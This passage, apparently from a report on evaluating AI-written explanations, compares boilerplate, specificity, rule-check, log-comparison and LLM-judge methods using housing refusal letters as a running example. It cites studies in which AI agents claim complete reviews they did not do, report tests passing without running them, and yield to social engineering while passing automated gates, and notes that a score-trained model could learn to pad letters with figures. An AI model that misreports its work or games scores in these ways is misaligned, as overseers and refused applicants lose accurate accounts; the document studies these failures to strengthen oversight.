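The first archive gives roughly the result the authority would hope for. The score catches A but passes B and can't separate C from D.

In the second archive, the authority has improved its letters, so the plain opening is now the common phrase and letter A is rare. Letters B and C put their opening and their reason in one sentence, so the score counts the whole sentence as boilerplate. In letter D, it counts only the first sentence, 8 of the 34 words. In the third archive, the authority sends letter A to nearly everyone, and the fourth step treats it as required wording, so the office with the worst letters is recorded as having no boilerplate.

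As a check, Lang and Stice-Lawrence also tried exempting any sentence that contained potentially informative numbers. This didn't change their conclusions, which concerned averages over thousands of companies, but it can make a large difference to a single letter. If the program looked for digits, the exemption would clear B and C in the second archive and leave D with the highest boilerplate score of the four.

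The measure also assumes that different writers rarely produce identical phrases by chance, even on the same topic. Language models undermine this assumption because a single model may now write all of an authority's letters. It may repeat a phrase in thousands of letters because it tends to generate that phrase, or it may reword letter A for every family, so that each version scores 0%.

### Counting names, amounts and dates

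Another approach is to count the details that boilerplate usually lacks. *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures* (Hope, Hu and Lu, 2016) does this for the section of US annual reports that describes a company's main risks. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates these reports, had told companies to avoid listing risks that could apply to any company. One SEC reviewer told Eagle Materials, a building-materials company, that a note about the economy affecting its pension assets was "too broad and generic", and asked why the risk would be particular to that company. The test for boilerplate in a refusal letter is similar.

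The measure is

specificity = (names of people, places and organisations + percentages + sums of money + times + dates) / all words

A standard language-processing tool finds the items. In the researchers' example, "One of our geographic segments relies heavily on one supplier" scores zero, while "Our China business heavily relies on Microsoft for supply" scores 0.22 because two of its nine words are names.

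Hope and colleagues had accounting students score a random sample of risk sections by hand, and the students' scores correlated highly with the formula's. They also found that share prices moved more and trading was heavier around the publication of reports with more specific risk sections. To test whether the score merely reflected lasting traits of the companies, they compared scores from reports filed in 2006 with market reactions from 2001 to 2004, before the SEC required the section. They found no significant relationship, which makes the main result more convincing.

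The students' scores make this a better-validated measure of wording than the repeated-phrase score, but it measures whether text is specific, not whether it is true. Companies can be sued for publishing false figures, so specific statements are probably accurate more often in annual reports than in a language model's explanations.

| Letter | Specific items | Words | Items per 1,000 words |
|---|---|---|---|
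| A | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 17 | 59 |
| C | 2 | 15 | 133 |
| D | 2 | 34 | 59 |

The score again identifies A as boilerplate. But B, which gives a false reason, scores the same as D, which gives both true reasons. C scores well above D because D's extra words, about the home and how the two grounds combine, include no names or numbers. If items are counted without dividing by length, C and D tie at two each. B, C and D would all compare well with US annual reports, where Dyer and colleagues found a median of about 51 items per 1,000 words.

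An explainer can also raise the score without explaining anything, as in this letter: "After careful review of your income of $48,000 and your assets of $130,000, we have concluded that your application does not meet our eligibility criteria." It has two amounts in 25 words, or 80 per 1,000, which is higher than letter D's score, but it is just letter A with two figures copied from the file. If the authority used the score as a reward in training, the model would probably learn to do this early.

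Specific details affect human readers too. *How Causal Focus and Specificity in Risk Factor Disclosures Jointly Affect Investor Judgments* reports controlled experiments in which specific names and quantities made people more willing to invest when the text was about the causes of a risk. The details made the uncertainty feel more knowable. Letter B's exact income figure might reassure a family in the same way.

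The repeated-phrase and specificity scores miss different kinds of boilerplate. *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* (2018), a working paper, argues that researchers shouldn't treat them as two versions of one measure, since standardised text and non-specific text are different things. If a model rewords letter A for every family, the repeated-phrase score won't catch it, but its specificity score will still be zero. The version with copied figures scores well on specificity, but a phrase counter can recognise the repeated sentence if the program first replaces every amount with a placeholder. An authority that uses both scores would catch more boilerplate, but B would still pass.

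### What essay scoring adds

Automated essay graders have had similar trouble. Researchers at the testing organisation ETS have used "shell" to mean framing language that can surround almost any argument. Les Perelman, a former director of undergraduate writing at MIT, and a group of students built the BABEL generator to show that such graders would give high marks to grammatical nonsense.

More recent work on student writing shows that a text can be specific without names or numbers. *Lessons Learned in Assessing Student Reflections with LLMs* (Elaraby and Litman, 2025) used 17,509 short reflections on science and engineering classes. Trained college students had scored each reflection from 1 (vague) to 4 (specific). Asked what was most interesting, one student wrote only "Writing the problem statement" and got a 4. Another wrote two sentences about finding nothing interesting and barely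 being able to pay attention on a Friday, and got a 1. The formula for company reports would probably rank the second reflection higher, because it mentions a day of the week and the first has no names or numbers. Length is also a poor guide, since reflections with the lowest score were as long as 135 words.

A program can learn such distinctions from examples. Elaraby and Litman trained a small language model, DistilBERT, on 6,680 scored reflections from other courses. They measured its agreement with the human scores by quadratic weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Perfect agreement is 1. The trained model reached 0.658, close to the 0.668 between human scorers. The best of three general-purpose models, given written instructions and a few similar examples, reached 0.624. All three had only 7 or 8 billion parameters,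 so the result is weak evidence about current frontier models.

This suggests that the housing authority could use a few thousand scored letters to build a much better detector of vagueness than a phrase list. But the detector would still analyze only the text, and nothing in the wording of letter B shows that $48,000 is within the limit.

### Checking that the fields are full

Developers often make a model put its answer into a form so that software can check each part. The housing form might have fields for the outcome, the rule applied, the evidence and the route of appeal, and a gate would block any letter with an empty field. Letter B passes with "income limit" in the rule field and "$48,000" in the evidence field. Letter A can also pass, with "eligibility criteria" and "all relevant factors", unless the gate requires an amount as evidence.

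*Evaluation Theater*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tested a gate of this kind in a simulated security-operations pipeline with eight frontier models. The gate checked whether a model's structured output had addressed the evidence. The models changed their verdicts in 193 trials. The change was legitimate in 144 of these and resulted from social engineering, meaning manipulation by someone who wanted a different verdict, in the other 49. The gate gave all 193 changed verdicts a perfect completeness score and blocked none. Because the scores were identical, the gate's AUROC for telling legitimate changes from manipulated ones was 0.5, the same as guessing.

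The researchers then built a Cognitive Compliance Index from content signals in the answers that the gate ignored. Its AUROC was 0.934 (95% confidence interval 0.899 to 0.966). A legitimate change and a capitulation can therefore have identical structure but differ in content.

That is encouraging for methods that inspect text, but the task may have been easier in this setting than it would be with refusal letters. Some of the models wrote in their structured output that they suspected manipulation, then changed the verdict anyway, which gives a program that inspects content something to find. Letter B contains no hint that anything is wrong, so an index has no comparable signal to use.

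### Literal matching by a language model

Some evaluators tell an LLM judge to match wording, as a phrase list does. *PLAWBENCH* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 850 questions on Chinese legal practice, with about 12,500 criteria written by legal experts. For case analysis, the answer must have separate headed parts for the conclusion, case facts, reasoning and statutes. The judge's instructions call for "Strict Literal Matching", which means giving points for what the answer mentions, deducting them for what it omits, and inferring nothing. For legal consultations, where the model's task is to ask the client questions, the judge need not assess accuracy.

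Mahmoud and colleagues found that about a third of their verifiers' wrong credits were for things the answer never stated. A judge that may not infer anything should make fewer of these mistakes, but how well literal matching works depends on what the criteria ask for. Letter B earns the points if the criterion is "cites a figure from the file", but only C and D earn them if it is "says that assets of $130,000 exceed the limit of $100,000".

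Shi and colleagues mostly wrote criteria of the second kind, which include the right answer. One criterion awards points for concluding that a company can demand payment of a debt of 18.88 million yuan with interest, and deducts two points if the answer omits the amount. Literal matching then checks the response against a reference answer, which someone has to write for every case.

The researchers compared three candidate judges with human experts. Scores from the one they chose, Gemini 3.0 Pro, correlated with the experts' scores at 0.81 on case analysis, 0.72 on drafting documents and 0.86 on consultations. GPT-5.1 did about as well on the first two, but its correlation on consultations was only 0.47. Even a literal rule can therefore produce different scores depending on which language model applies it.

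The benchmark also shows that reciting the facts reveals little about the reasoning. Here are two models' scores on case analysis, as percentages of the available points.

| Part of the answer | Qwen 4B (instruct) | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Case facts | 90.0 | 83.6 |
| Conclusion | 52.6 | 69.8 |
| Reasoning | 44.8 | 65.5 |
| Statutes | 23.8 | 53.6 |

The small Qwen model restated the facts better than a much stronger model but did far worse at everything else. A scorer that mainly checked for facts from the case file would have rated the small model higher.

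### The case for rules, and the problem of legal wording

Rules are still useful for rejecting bad letters, even though passing them proves little. A letter that contains no facts from the file and names no rule is very unlikely to be a substantive explanation. An authority can run the rules on every letter it has ever sent at almost no cost, and a fixed program gives the same letter the same score each time if the archive doesn't change. If a caseworker disputes a result, the authority can point to the phrase or the empty field responsible.

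These rules are also useful for showing trends that nobody would notice in single documents. Dyer and colleagues found that between 1996 and 2013 the median US annual report grew from about 23,000 words to almost 50,000, while the amount of boilerplate tripled and specificity fell. Three subjects covered by new regulatory requirements accounted for virtually all the growth in length and much of the change in wording. Companies for which a requirement was less relevant often responded with text especially high in boilerplate. If the housing authority required every letter to discuss income, assets and home ownership, letters to families who failed only one test might well contain more boilerplate too.

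One objection to these scores is that legal text is repeated for good reason. Every refused family needs the same information about how to appeal, and wording that a court has already accepted is safer than new wording. *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* found evidence that standard text protects companies, despite official guidance against it. Judges were less likely to find longer, less specific risk sections inadequate, and the SEC was less likely to send a critical letter about risk sections that resembled those of other companies in the industry. One court approved a company's warnings because they were virtually identical to language that an appeals court had already accepted.

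The usual answer is to mask standard text before scoring. Suppose the authority adds a 25-word notice to every letter, naming the appeals tribunal and giving a deadline. Letter A now has two specific items in 44 words, so its specificity rises from 0 to 45 per 1,000, although it explains the refusal no better. Masking the notice brings its specificity back to 0.

The authority knows which sentences the law requires, so it can mask those exact sentences and score everything else. Lang and Stice-Lawrence instead masked text by frequency, which made sense for thousands of reports under dozens of legal systems. In a single office, as the third archive showed, that method can also hide the boilerplate it was meant to find. The authority shouldn't mask text merely because it is official. The paragraph that Posner criticised in Bjornson was an official template, and masking it would have hidden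 the boilerplate the court was complaining about.

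## Checking the stated reasons against the rules, the facts and the record

Letter B passed every check on wording, but anyone with the authority's rules can see its error at once. An evaluator who has the rules and the family's file can check whether the stated reasons are true and whether they justify a refusal.

A program can't compare an ordinary English sentence with a rule, so evaluators usually work in two stages. First, a language model lists the claims in the letter in a fixed form. Then an ordinary program compares the list with the rules and the file. For letter B, the list has one entry:

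condition: income over the limit; judgment: true; evidence: $48,000

The program looks up the limit, works out that 48,000 > 60,000 is false, and rejects the claim.

The model that extracts the claims must not be given the answer key. A model given a key that lists the family's home as a ground for refusal might interpret a phrase like "your current circumstances" as a reference to the home. The verifiers that Mahmoud and colleagues studied often made this mistake. The program can safely use the key because it only matches entries and does not interpret prose.

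### Five checks on the grounds for a decision

In *RGDT-Bench*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied this method to 86,784 responses from six language models. They call the stated grounds for a decision its warrant, a term from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. The benchmark has four kinds of task.

| Task | Subject | What the model must judge |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Whether and how a policy applies | The answer to the policy question |
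| Contract | What a contract's clauses imply | Two to six conditions |
| Regulation | Administrative rules applied to a person's situation | One to seven conditions, some of them alternatives |
| Transaction | Whether a basketball transaction complies with the rules | Which transaction it is, and whether it complies |

Each case has a hidden reference that lists the required judgments, the rules and evidence behind them, and the logic that combines them. The models wrote out their reasoning and submitted a decision separately. GPT-5.6 Sol then extracted the claims from the reasoning, without access to the reference or the submitted decision, and a program ran five checks:

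1. **Rule use.** Each judgment rests on the rule that governs it.
2. **Condition.** The reasoning includes every required judgment, and each one is right.
3. **Evidence.** The facts supplied support each judgment. Citing a passage is not enough if the passage doesn't support the point.
4. **Aggregation.** All the required judgments enter the final step and combine by the correct logic.
5. **Outcome.** The decision is right.

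Some cases have more than one acceptable reference. If R is 1 for a passed check and 0 for a failed one, the completeness of a response is

W = max over references w of (R₁ × R₂ × R₃ × R₄ × R₅)

Failing any one check makes the product zero. Taking the maximum means that a response needs to match only one of the references, but it has to pass all five checks against that reference.

For the housing case, suppose the reference requires both grounds for refusal, the assets and the home.

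| Check | A (generic) | B (income) | C (assets) | D (assets and home) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule use | Fail | Fail | Assets only | Pass |
| Condition | Fail | Fail | Assets only | Pass |
| Evidence | Fail | Fail | Assets only | Pass |
| Aggregation | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Outcome | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Complete | No | No | No | Yes |

All four letters pass the outcome check, so an evaluator who looked only at decisions would rate them equally.

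Whether letter D passes depends on how the authority writes the reference. The contract references in the benchmark require a judgment on every condition, including those that didn't decide the case. By that standard D is incomplete too, because it never mentions that the family's income was within the limit. The authority could reasonably choose whether or not to require letters to mention satisfied conditions. A sentence about income would tell the family that they don't need to earn less, but a letter that discussed twenty satisfied conditions would be hard to read.

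The checks also can't show whether the model acted on the stated grounds, so letter D would pass all five even if the family's surname had caused the refusal. Passing doesn't establish recourse validity either, which evaluators have to test by changing the facts.

### Correct decisions with incomplete grounds

On average, the six models left out or got wrong some of the grounds for 40.2% of their correct decisions. The rate ranged from 24.8% for Qwen3.5-27B, which got 87.7% of decisions right, to 76.7% for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. In each of the three model families, the larger model gave complete grounds more often. All six are open-weight models well short of the current frontier, so the best models of late 2026 probably do better.

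Many incomplete responses failed more than one check. The table shows how often the correct but incomplete responses failed each check. It also shows each check's share of the failures when every response counts once, split equally among the checks it failed.

| Check | Responses that failed it | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|
| Rule use | 44.5% | 36.4% |
| Evidence | 33.9% | 25.2% |
| Aggregation | 41.6% | 23.2% |
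| Condition | 32.3% | 15.2% |

The largest share therefore comes from judgments not supported by the proper rule. An example would be "your assets are too high" in a refusal letter that doesn't mention the limit.

The standard is strict. In one recorded case, a contract question depended on three conditions, and the answer was negative if the contract contradicted any of them. The model judged all three correctly, found that the contract contradicted one, and concluded that the answer was negative. Zhao and colleagues count this as incomplete because the model's final step used only the contradicted condition, though most people would accept the argument. But this strictness explains only a small part of the result, since dropping the aggregation check lowers the average from 40.2% to 35.7%.

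More importantly, the researchers checked the working that the models wrote on the way to an answer, and the prompts didn't always ask for every ground. An explainer told to write a full statement of reasons might do considerably better. The 40.2% figure is good evidence that a correct decision doesn't guarantee complete grounds, but a poor estimate of how many refusal letters are incomplete.

Completeness fell by an average of 6.7 percentage points when the researchers supplied longer excerpts of the original contract or rule manual, compared with the same cases in short form. Adding a few misleading passages to the short form made almost no difference.

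The labels contain errors too. Human reviewers examined 360 responses with the reference in front of them and agreed with the automatic label on 84.2%. They agreed with 92.7% of the method's "complete" labels, but the method gave that label to only 78.5% of the responses they considered complete. Roughly three quarters of the disagreements were therefore complete responses that the method had labelled incomplete, so the true rate of incomplete grounds may well be lower than 40.2%. Agreement varied by task, from 97.2% on policy questions to 79.6% on regulations, where the logic can be more complicated.

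### Scoring completeness without the answer key

Writing a reference for every case is expensive, so an authority would like to know whether a model can judge completeness from the case and the response alone. Zhao and colleagues tested seventeen existing evaluators (fourteen LLM judges and three pretrained scoring models). They also trained three reward models, which read a response and return a single score. The table gives AUROC as a percentage, so 50 is no better than guessing.

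| Evaluator | All responses | Correct decisions only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol as judge | 70.19 | 53.44 |
| Qwen3.5-4B as judge | 68.49 | 57.69 |
| Reward model trained on outcomes, sees only the decision | 67.31 | 51.86 |
| Reward model trained on outcomes, sees the reasoning | 72.99 | 58.87 |
| Reward model trained on completeness labels | 79.93 | 69.24 |

Of the seventeen evaluators, GPT-5.6 Sol did best when all responses were counted, and the small Qwen model did best when only correct decisions were counted. Evaluators look much better when all responses are counted because a wrong decision fails the outcome check and so can never count as complete. An evaluator that spots wrong decisions therefore gets credit for detecting incomplete grounds, even if it ignores the grounds.

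The size of this effect is easy to work out. The test set had 1,782 complete responses and 1,782 incomplete ones, and 844 of the incomplete ones had the wrong decision. Imagine an evaluator that recognises every wrong decision and gives all the correct ones the same score. It ranks a complete response above the 844 and ties with the other 938, so, leaving aside the benchmark's averaging across tasks,

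AUROC = (844 + ½ × 938) / 1,782 ≈ 0.74

That is higher than any of the seventeen evaluators achieved on all responses. The reward model in the third row of the table shows the same thing in practice. Without access to the reasoning, it scored 67.31% on all responses but fell to about chance on correct decisions. To find out whether a judge can detect poor grounds, an authority should therefore test it only on correct decisions.

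The judges' results are weaker evidence of poor skill than they appear, though, because the judges' instructions allowed "harmless omissions" and the labels didn't. A judge that passed the contract response described above would have followed its instructions and still been marked wrong. The 57.69% therefore reflects this mismatch as well as any lack of skill, and the experiment can't separate the two.

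The comparison between reward models is cleaner because the last two in the table had the same base model, inputs and training weights, and differed only in what they learned to predict. Training on completeness labels added about 10 points among correct decisions. There was an improvement in all four tasks, but the model had trained on other cases from those same tasks. At the chosen pass mark, the model trained on completeness labels passed 84.2% of the complete responses and caught 33.6% of the incomplete ones, compared with 20.7% caught by the model trained on outcomes. At a catch rate of 33.6%, a housing authority that relied on the model would still send out about two thirds of its incomplete letters.

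### Citing a rule and using it

Counting the rules that an explanation cites is a cheaper check. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RuleWeaver*, gave eleven models 96 invented scenarios and a pool of 200 rules, of which five were relevant to each scenario. They measured

rule recall = relevant rules cited / relevant rules

rule precision = rules cited and correctly applied / rules cited

In the housing case, a letter that simply cites all three rules has perfect recall. Its precision depends on whether it applies them correctly, which the researchers used an LLM judge to decide. Recall alone is therefore easy to game, and assessing precision requires most of the same work as the five checks.

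An LLM judge also scored the answers against a rubric for each scenario. The models earned 82.8% of the available points for citing rules in the required format, but only 14.2% for following the chain of reasoning in which one rule's conclusion feeds into the next. The second figure is so low partly because the judge gave no partial credit on any criterion. The researchers had also switched off the models' extended reasoning where they could, so these scores understate what the models can do.

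Even among answers that cited all five relevant rules, 74.9% had errors in connecting the steps. A letter that cites many rules can explain as little as letter A.

### When the decision comes from a score

The disability scoring system that Pasquale and Malgieri imagined has no readable rules to check the stated reasons against. Evaluators can sometimes use a table that estimates how much each fact raised or lowered the score instead. SHAP, a common method for producing such tables, compares the model's output across many combinations of the facts.

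Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, had one model write a narrative from a SHAP table and another extract three things about each fact it mentioned: its value, the direction of its effect and its rank in importance. A program then computed the accuracy of each:

accuracy = extracted items that match the table / items extracted

If a letter gives the family's income as $84,000 when the file has $48,000, value accuracy drops. If it says a long wait for housing counted against them when it counted in their favour, direction accuracy drops. Rank accuracy is a little harsher because, as *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) points out, a letter that swaps the first and third most important facts gets two ranks wrong through one mistake.

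A more serious weakness of this formula is that it doesn't penalize boilerplate. When a narrative uses a vague word such as "many" instead of a number, the extraction yields no value, and the program leaves that item out of the calculation. Replacing a wrong figure with "your finances" therefore raises a letter's value accuracy, and letter A contains nothing that could be wrong. We also need to measure how much of the table the letter covers, and *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026) reports such a measure. The same study also looks for mentions of protected attributes that the scoring model never received. Any such mention must have come from the explainer, so it can't be a reason for the score.

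All of this assumes that the table is right. If the table misdescribes the decision, a letter that matches it perfectly can misdescribe it too. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and note that SHAP has its critics.

### Comparing "we reviewed your file" with the log

"After careful review of all relevant factors" is boilerplate, but it is also a factual claim about what the authority did. If an AI agent handled the application, its software probably kept a log of the documents it opened and the searches it ran. An evaluator can compare the claim with the log.

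*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test. They asked twelve models to review sets of files, such as a team's backlog or the code of a billing service, and to report how they had scoped the review. A program worked out from the log which files each agent had looked at, and a single distinctive line from a file was enough for it to count. Even by this generous standard, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those runs, the final report was misleading because it claimed a complete review or didn't disclose the gap.

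The researchers had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that had opened everything. For a refused applicant, the equivalent of a planted defect might be a doctor's letter on page 40. The researchers chose large, scattered collections of files because smaller ones didn't reliably produce false claims, so such claims should be much less common with a thin housing file.

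A refusal may also rest on something the agent failed to find, as in "you have not supplied proof of income". To justify that sentence, the agent has to have looked where the proof would be. Flynt (2026), in *GroundEval*, scores such claims by comparing the log with a list of the places an agent should have searched. In one case, the agent had to establish whether a certain page existed in a simulated company's records. It answered that no such page existed, without ever opening the page, which was on the list. Its answer scored 0 and its search scored 0.273. For questions about absence, the search carries 70% of the weight, which gives

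combined score = 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 0.273 = 0.191

Flynt gave the same answer to two LLM judges. Kimi-K2.6 scored it 0.90 and praised the agent for checking "all Confluence activity on that date" (Confluence is the software that held the page). ChatGPT-5.5 scored it 0.85. This is a single case, and the judges received only the question and the agent's answer. They might well have caught the problem if they had also seen the log. But a refused applicant who receives a fluent letter can't see the log either.

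Comparing claims with logs is hard because someone or something still has to decide which log entry supports which claim. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) used a small language model to check claims in coding agents' reports that simple matching rules couldn't settle. On a sample of 99 claims, the model labelled 67% as supported by the log, while a human reviewer labelled 36% as supported. One agent reported that all tests had passed, but the log showed only searches through the test files.

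They also found that when agents departed from their plans, the agents' reports tended to resemble the plans more than the work they had done. An agent with a standard checklist for housing applications might similarly report completing the whole checklist after skipping half of it.

Stronger models seem to do this much better. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of 435 reports. The researchers' detector, which used GPT-6 Astra and a list of common kinds of misreporting, reached a macro-F1 of 93.06%. This measure averages performance on faithful and unfaithful reports, so a detector can't score well by favouring the more common kind. The same model scored about 13 points lower when given the log and a one-line request. But in a separate collection of 395 disputed claims,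 the researchers couldn't classify 56 because the records didn't establish what had happened.

Logs also have limits. If the authority's software pastes the whole application into the model's prompt, the log won't show the model opening any files, although the model had all of it. Even when a log shows that the model opened the doctor's letter, it can't show that the letter affected the decision.

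### References that are missing or contestable

Someone has to write the reference, and any mistake in it carries over into every score. For example, the honest letter in the month with no homes would fail against a reference built from the three eligibility rules, as it would under the authority's rubric. Flynt uses software to draft the list of required searches from an observed run, and a person then corrects it. If the run didn't search the medical records, the draft will leave that search out, and the reviewer has to notice.

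Some standards have no single correct answer to check an explanation against. Whether a home is suitable is a matter of judgment, although the housing example has treated "owns a suitable home" as a plain fact. The family might own a two-room flat that houses five people and is an hour from the nearest school. A program can confirm that the flat is in the file, but two experienced housing officers could disagree about whether it is suitable, and each could give a substantive explanation.

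German law exams show how wide such disagreement can be. Students have to identify the legal norm, define its elements, tie each element to the facts and then conclude. In *BenGER*, Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) tested twelve AI systems on 596 such cases. When three experts independently graded the same answer, the gap between the highest and lowest mark averaged 23.9 points out of 100. The researchers therefore treat a grade as one draw from a range of plausible expert opinions. Their LLM judge's scores correlated with the experts' average at 0.76, and some of its disagreements with them involved answers that reached their result by a different route from the model solution. A program that accepted only one set of grounds would also misjudge such answers, because it would have no way to recognise a good alternative.

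The exams also show what boilerplate looks like under a discretionary standard. Nagl and colleagues warn that fluent writing can hide a missing third step, applying the norm to the facts. Among the strongest commercial systems, a typical failure was an answer of more than 2,000 words that earned at most half marks for that step. Letter D has a small version of this gap, since it asserts that the home is suitable but gives no supporting facts. An authority could require the letter to state the number of rooms and occupants, and a program could check those figures against the file, but a person would still have to decide whether two rooms are enough for five people.

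## Judging explanations by reading them: people and language models

An office with no reference to check an explanation against has to rely on the opinion of a person or an LLM judge. To test whether these readers notice boilerplate, researchers give them placebo explanations as a control. These are either generic or written for another case.

### People and empty reasons

The best-known experiment is older than AI explanations. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (1978), the psychologists Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz had an experimenter approach 120 people at a photocopier and ask to go first. The experimenter gave some people no reason, some a real reason (being in a rush), and the rest an empty one, "because I have to make copies", which is true of anyone who wants to use a photocopier. The favour was small or large, depending on how many pages the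 experimenter had to copy. The table shows the share of people who agreed.

| Favour | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% | 93% | 94% |
| Large | 24% | 24% | 42% |

The empty reason worked as well as the real one for a small favour, but for a large favour it worked no better than no reason, while the real reason still helped. People seem to have paid attention to the content only when agreeing would inconvenience them. The groups were small (15 or 16 people each for the small favour), and letting someone use a photocopier differs from judging an explanation. Still, the result suggests that a family that was refused will read letter A more critically than a supervisor who has two hundred letters to approve.

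Later experiments with computers have had mixed results. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) reviews several of them. Eiband and colleagues (2019) tested a system that recommended healthy choices and found that placebo explanations raised trust in it as much as real explanations did. Liu (2021) found that placebos increased trust only when readers believed the explanation came from a person, and Lee and colleagues (2022) found a similar pattern in perceptions of bias in comment moderation. Letter A might therefore reassure people more if a caseworker signed it.

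Shymanski and colleagues also ran their own experiment, on the age at which Americans should start drawing their Social Security pension. The best age depends on factors such as how long people live and whether they are married. The researchers gave 189 people ten practice cases, then ten test cases. After each practice case, the software showed everyone the best ages. One group received nothing more. A second group also received a placebo such as "Filing at 70 produces the most benefits in the long run for this individual", which only restates the answer. A third group received what the researchers call an actionable explanation, for instance that someone with a long lifespan should file later to get higher monthly payments.

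In the test, where nobody received explanations, people who had practised with placebo explanations were wrong by an average of 3.05 years, compared with 2.87 for those who had practised without explanations and 2.52 for those who had practised with actionable ones. The actionable group's error was significantly lower than the placebo group's, but not quite significantly lower than that of the group without explanations (p = 0.073). The actionable group also earned significantly larger accuracy bonuses than either of the other groups.

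The participants' ratings did not reflect this difference. Satisfaction with the software's explanations and help differed by no more than half a point on a seven-point scale between the placebo and actionable groups. But the placebo didn't improve satisfaction with the practice session compared with no explanation, so the study doesn't support the idea that any explanation satisfies people more than none.

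People's ratings of how much the explanations helped them tracked their own test results more closely than the kind of explanation they received. If a housing authority asked applicants to rate its letters, the ratings might therefore reflect who had been refused more than how helpful the letters were.

### How an LLM judge is set up

An LLM judge works from a prompt that tells it what to read and how to score it. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, print a typical example, which they used to grade legal decisions. Apart from the text to be graded, it has four parts:

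1. **A role.** The model is to grade like a senior adjudicator reviewing an examinee's work.
2. **A rubric.** Eight criteria carry between 1 point, for general style, and 30 points, for the use of legal provisions.
3. **An answer key.** This lists the findings a correct decision should contain.
4. **An output format.** The model returns a score and a list of deficiencies for each criterion, in a form that software can read.

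Designers can change any of these. Some have the judge choose between two texts instead of scoring one. Some leave out the answer key, so the judge must rely on its own knowledge, and some ask for a single overall score. Others require the judge to quote the passage behind each verdict, so a program can check that the quote appears in the text.

For refusal letters, the most important choice is probably whether to also give the judge the three housing rules. With the rules, it should easily catch the error in letter B.

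*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) lists three well-documented biases in LLM judges: they can favour an answer because of its position in the prompt, because it is longer, or because it came from their own model family. Designers can reduce these biases by swapping the order of the answers, limiting their length and using judges from several families, but these measures don't make a judge check whether the reasons in an explanation are true.

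### Placebo explanations with language models as readers

Lukassen and colleagues gave placebo explanations to language models. A program forecast a French household's weekly electricity use, and a SHAP table showed what influenced each forecast. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 turned the forecasts and tables into short written explanations. The same two models also served as the readers, and no people took part. For 60 forecasts, a reader had to say whether the error was small, medium, large or very large, and rate its confidence from 1 to 5.

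| Explanation the reader received | Accuracy | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.450 | 3.81 |
| Written for this forecast | 0.479 | 3.95 |
| Written for another forecast | 0.458 | 3.90 |

The differences in accuracy could easily be due to chance. The researchers conclude that explanations raise confidence regardless of their content. That may be right, but the evidence is weaker than their abstract suggests. The real explanations raised confidence significantly, while the increase from the placebos narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051).

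The accuracy figures are also weak evidence that the explanations were useless. Of the 60 forecasts, 29 had a medium error, so a reader who always answered "medium" would have scored 0.483 and beaten all three groups. In another experiment with the same task and background data, the order reversed, with accuracy of 0.417 without an explanation and 0.392 with the real one. Neither model could really do the task, with or without help. The explanations described what had pushed a forecast up or down, which reveals little about how wrong the forecast was. The readers also already had the same information in the SHAP table.

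In a further experiment, the same team altered the past consumption figures so that they no longer fitted the season, then ran the forecasts again. Readers flagged 30% of these forecasts as unreliable when they saw only the data, and 15% when they also had a written explanation. The explanations accurately described what the program had done with the bad figures, and made the result sound sensible.

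The same could happen at the housing authority. If a clerk types the family's income as $84,000 instead of $48,000, a clear letter explaining that the income is over the limit might make a reviewer less likely to check the payslips.

### Plausible reasons for wrong answers

In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test with 14 judges that can read both images and text. Each judge saw an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, but no answer key. The images included medical scans and charts. Of the 180 answers in the main set, 96 were wrong. The researchers kept the answers fixed and changed only the text that came with them.

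| Text with the answer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Plain justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Deliberately persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

An ordinary justification lowered the rejection of wrong answers as much as an argument designed to persuade. The researchers tried 41 persuasion techniques and found no correlation between the amount of rhetoric in a text and how much it lowered rejection.

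Judges also rejected fewer correct answers, which raises the question of whether explanations made them worse at telling right from wrong or just more lenient. Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, separates the two. If W is the share of wrong answers a judge rejects, C is the share of correct answers it rejects, and z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, then

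discrimination = z(W) − z(C)

strictness = ½ [z(W) + z(C)]

By the averages in the table, discrimination rises only slightly, from about 0.54 without an explanation to 0.61 with a plain justification, while strictness falls from −0.46 to −0.84. The researchers' judge-by-judge calculation gives nearly the same result. On average, explanations made the judges more willing to say yes to everything.

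This effect barely shows in overall accuracy, which fell by less than two percentage points because accepting more correct answers almost made up for accepting more wrong ones. A housing authority that used such a judge to find bad letters would care much more about the wrong letters the judge accepted.

Empty and unrelated texts had the opposite effect. The empty text, which is close to letter A, began "After carefully examining the image and considering all relevant factors" and went on in the same way without mentioning anything in the image. It made the judges slightly stricter. Reasoning borrowed from another question made them much stricter, and they rejected about 31 percentage points more of the correct answers than they did with no text.

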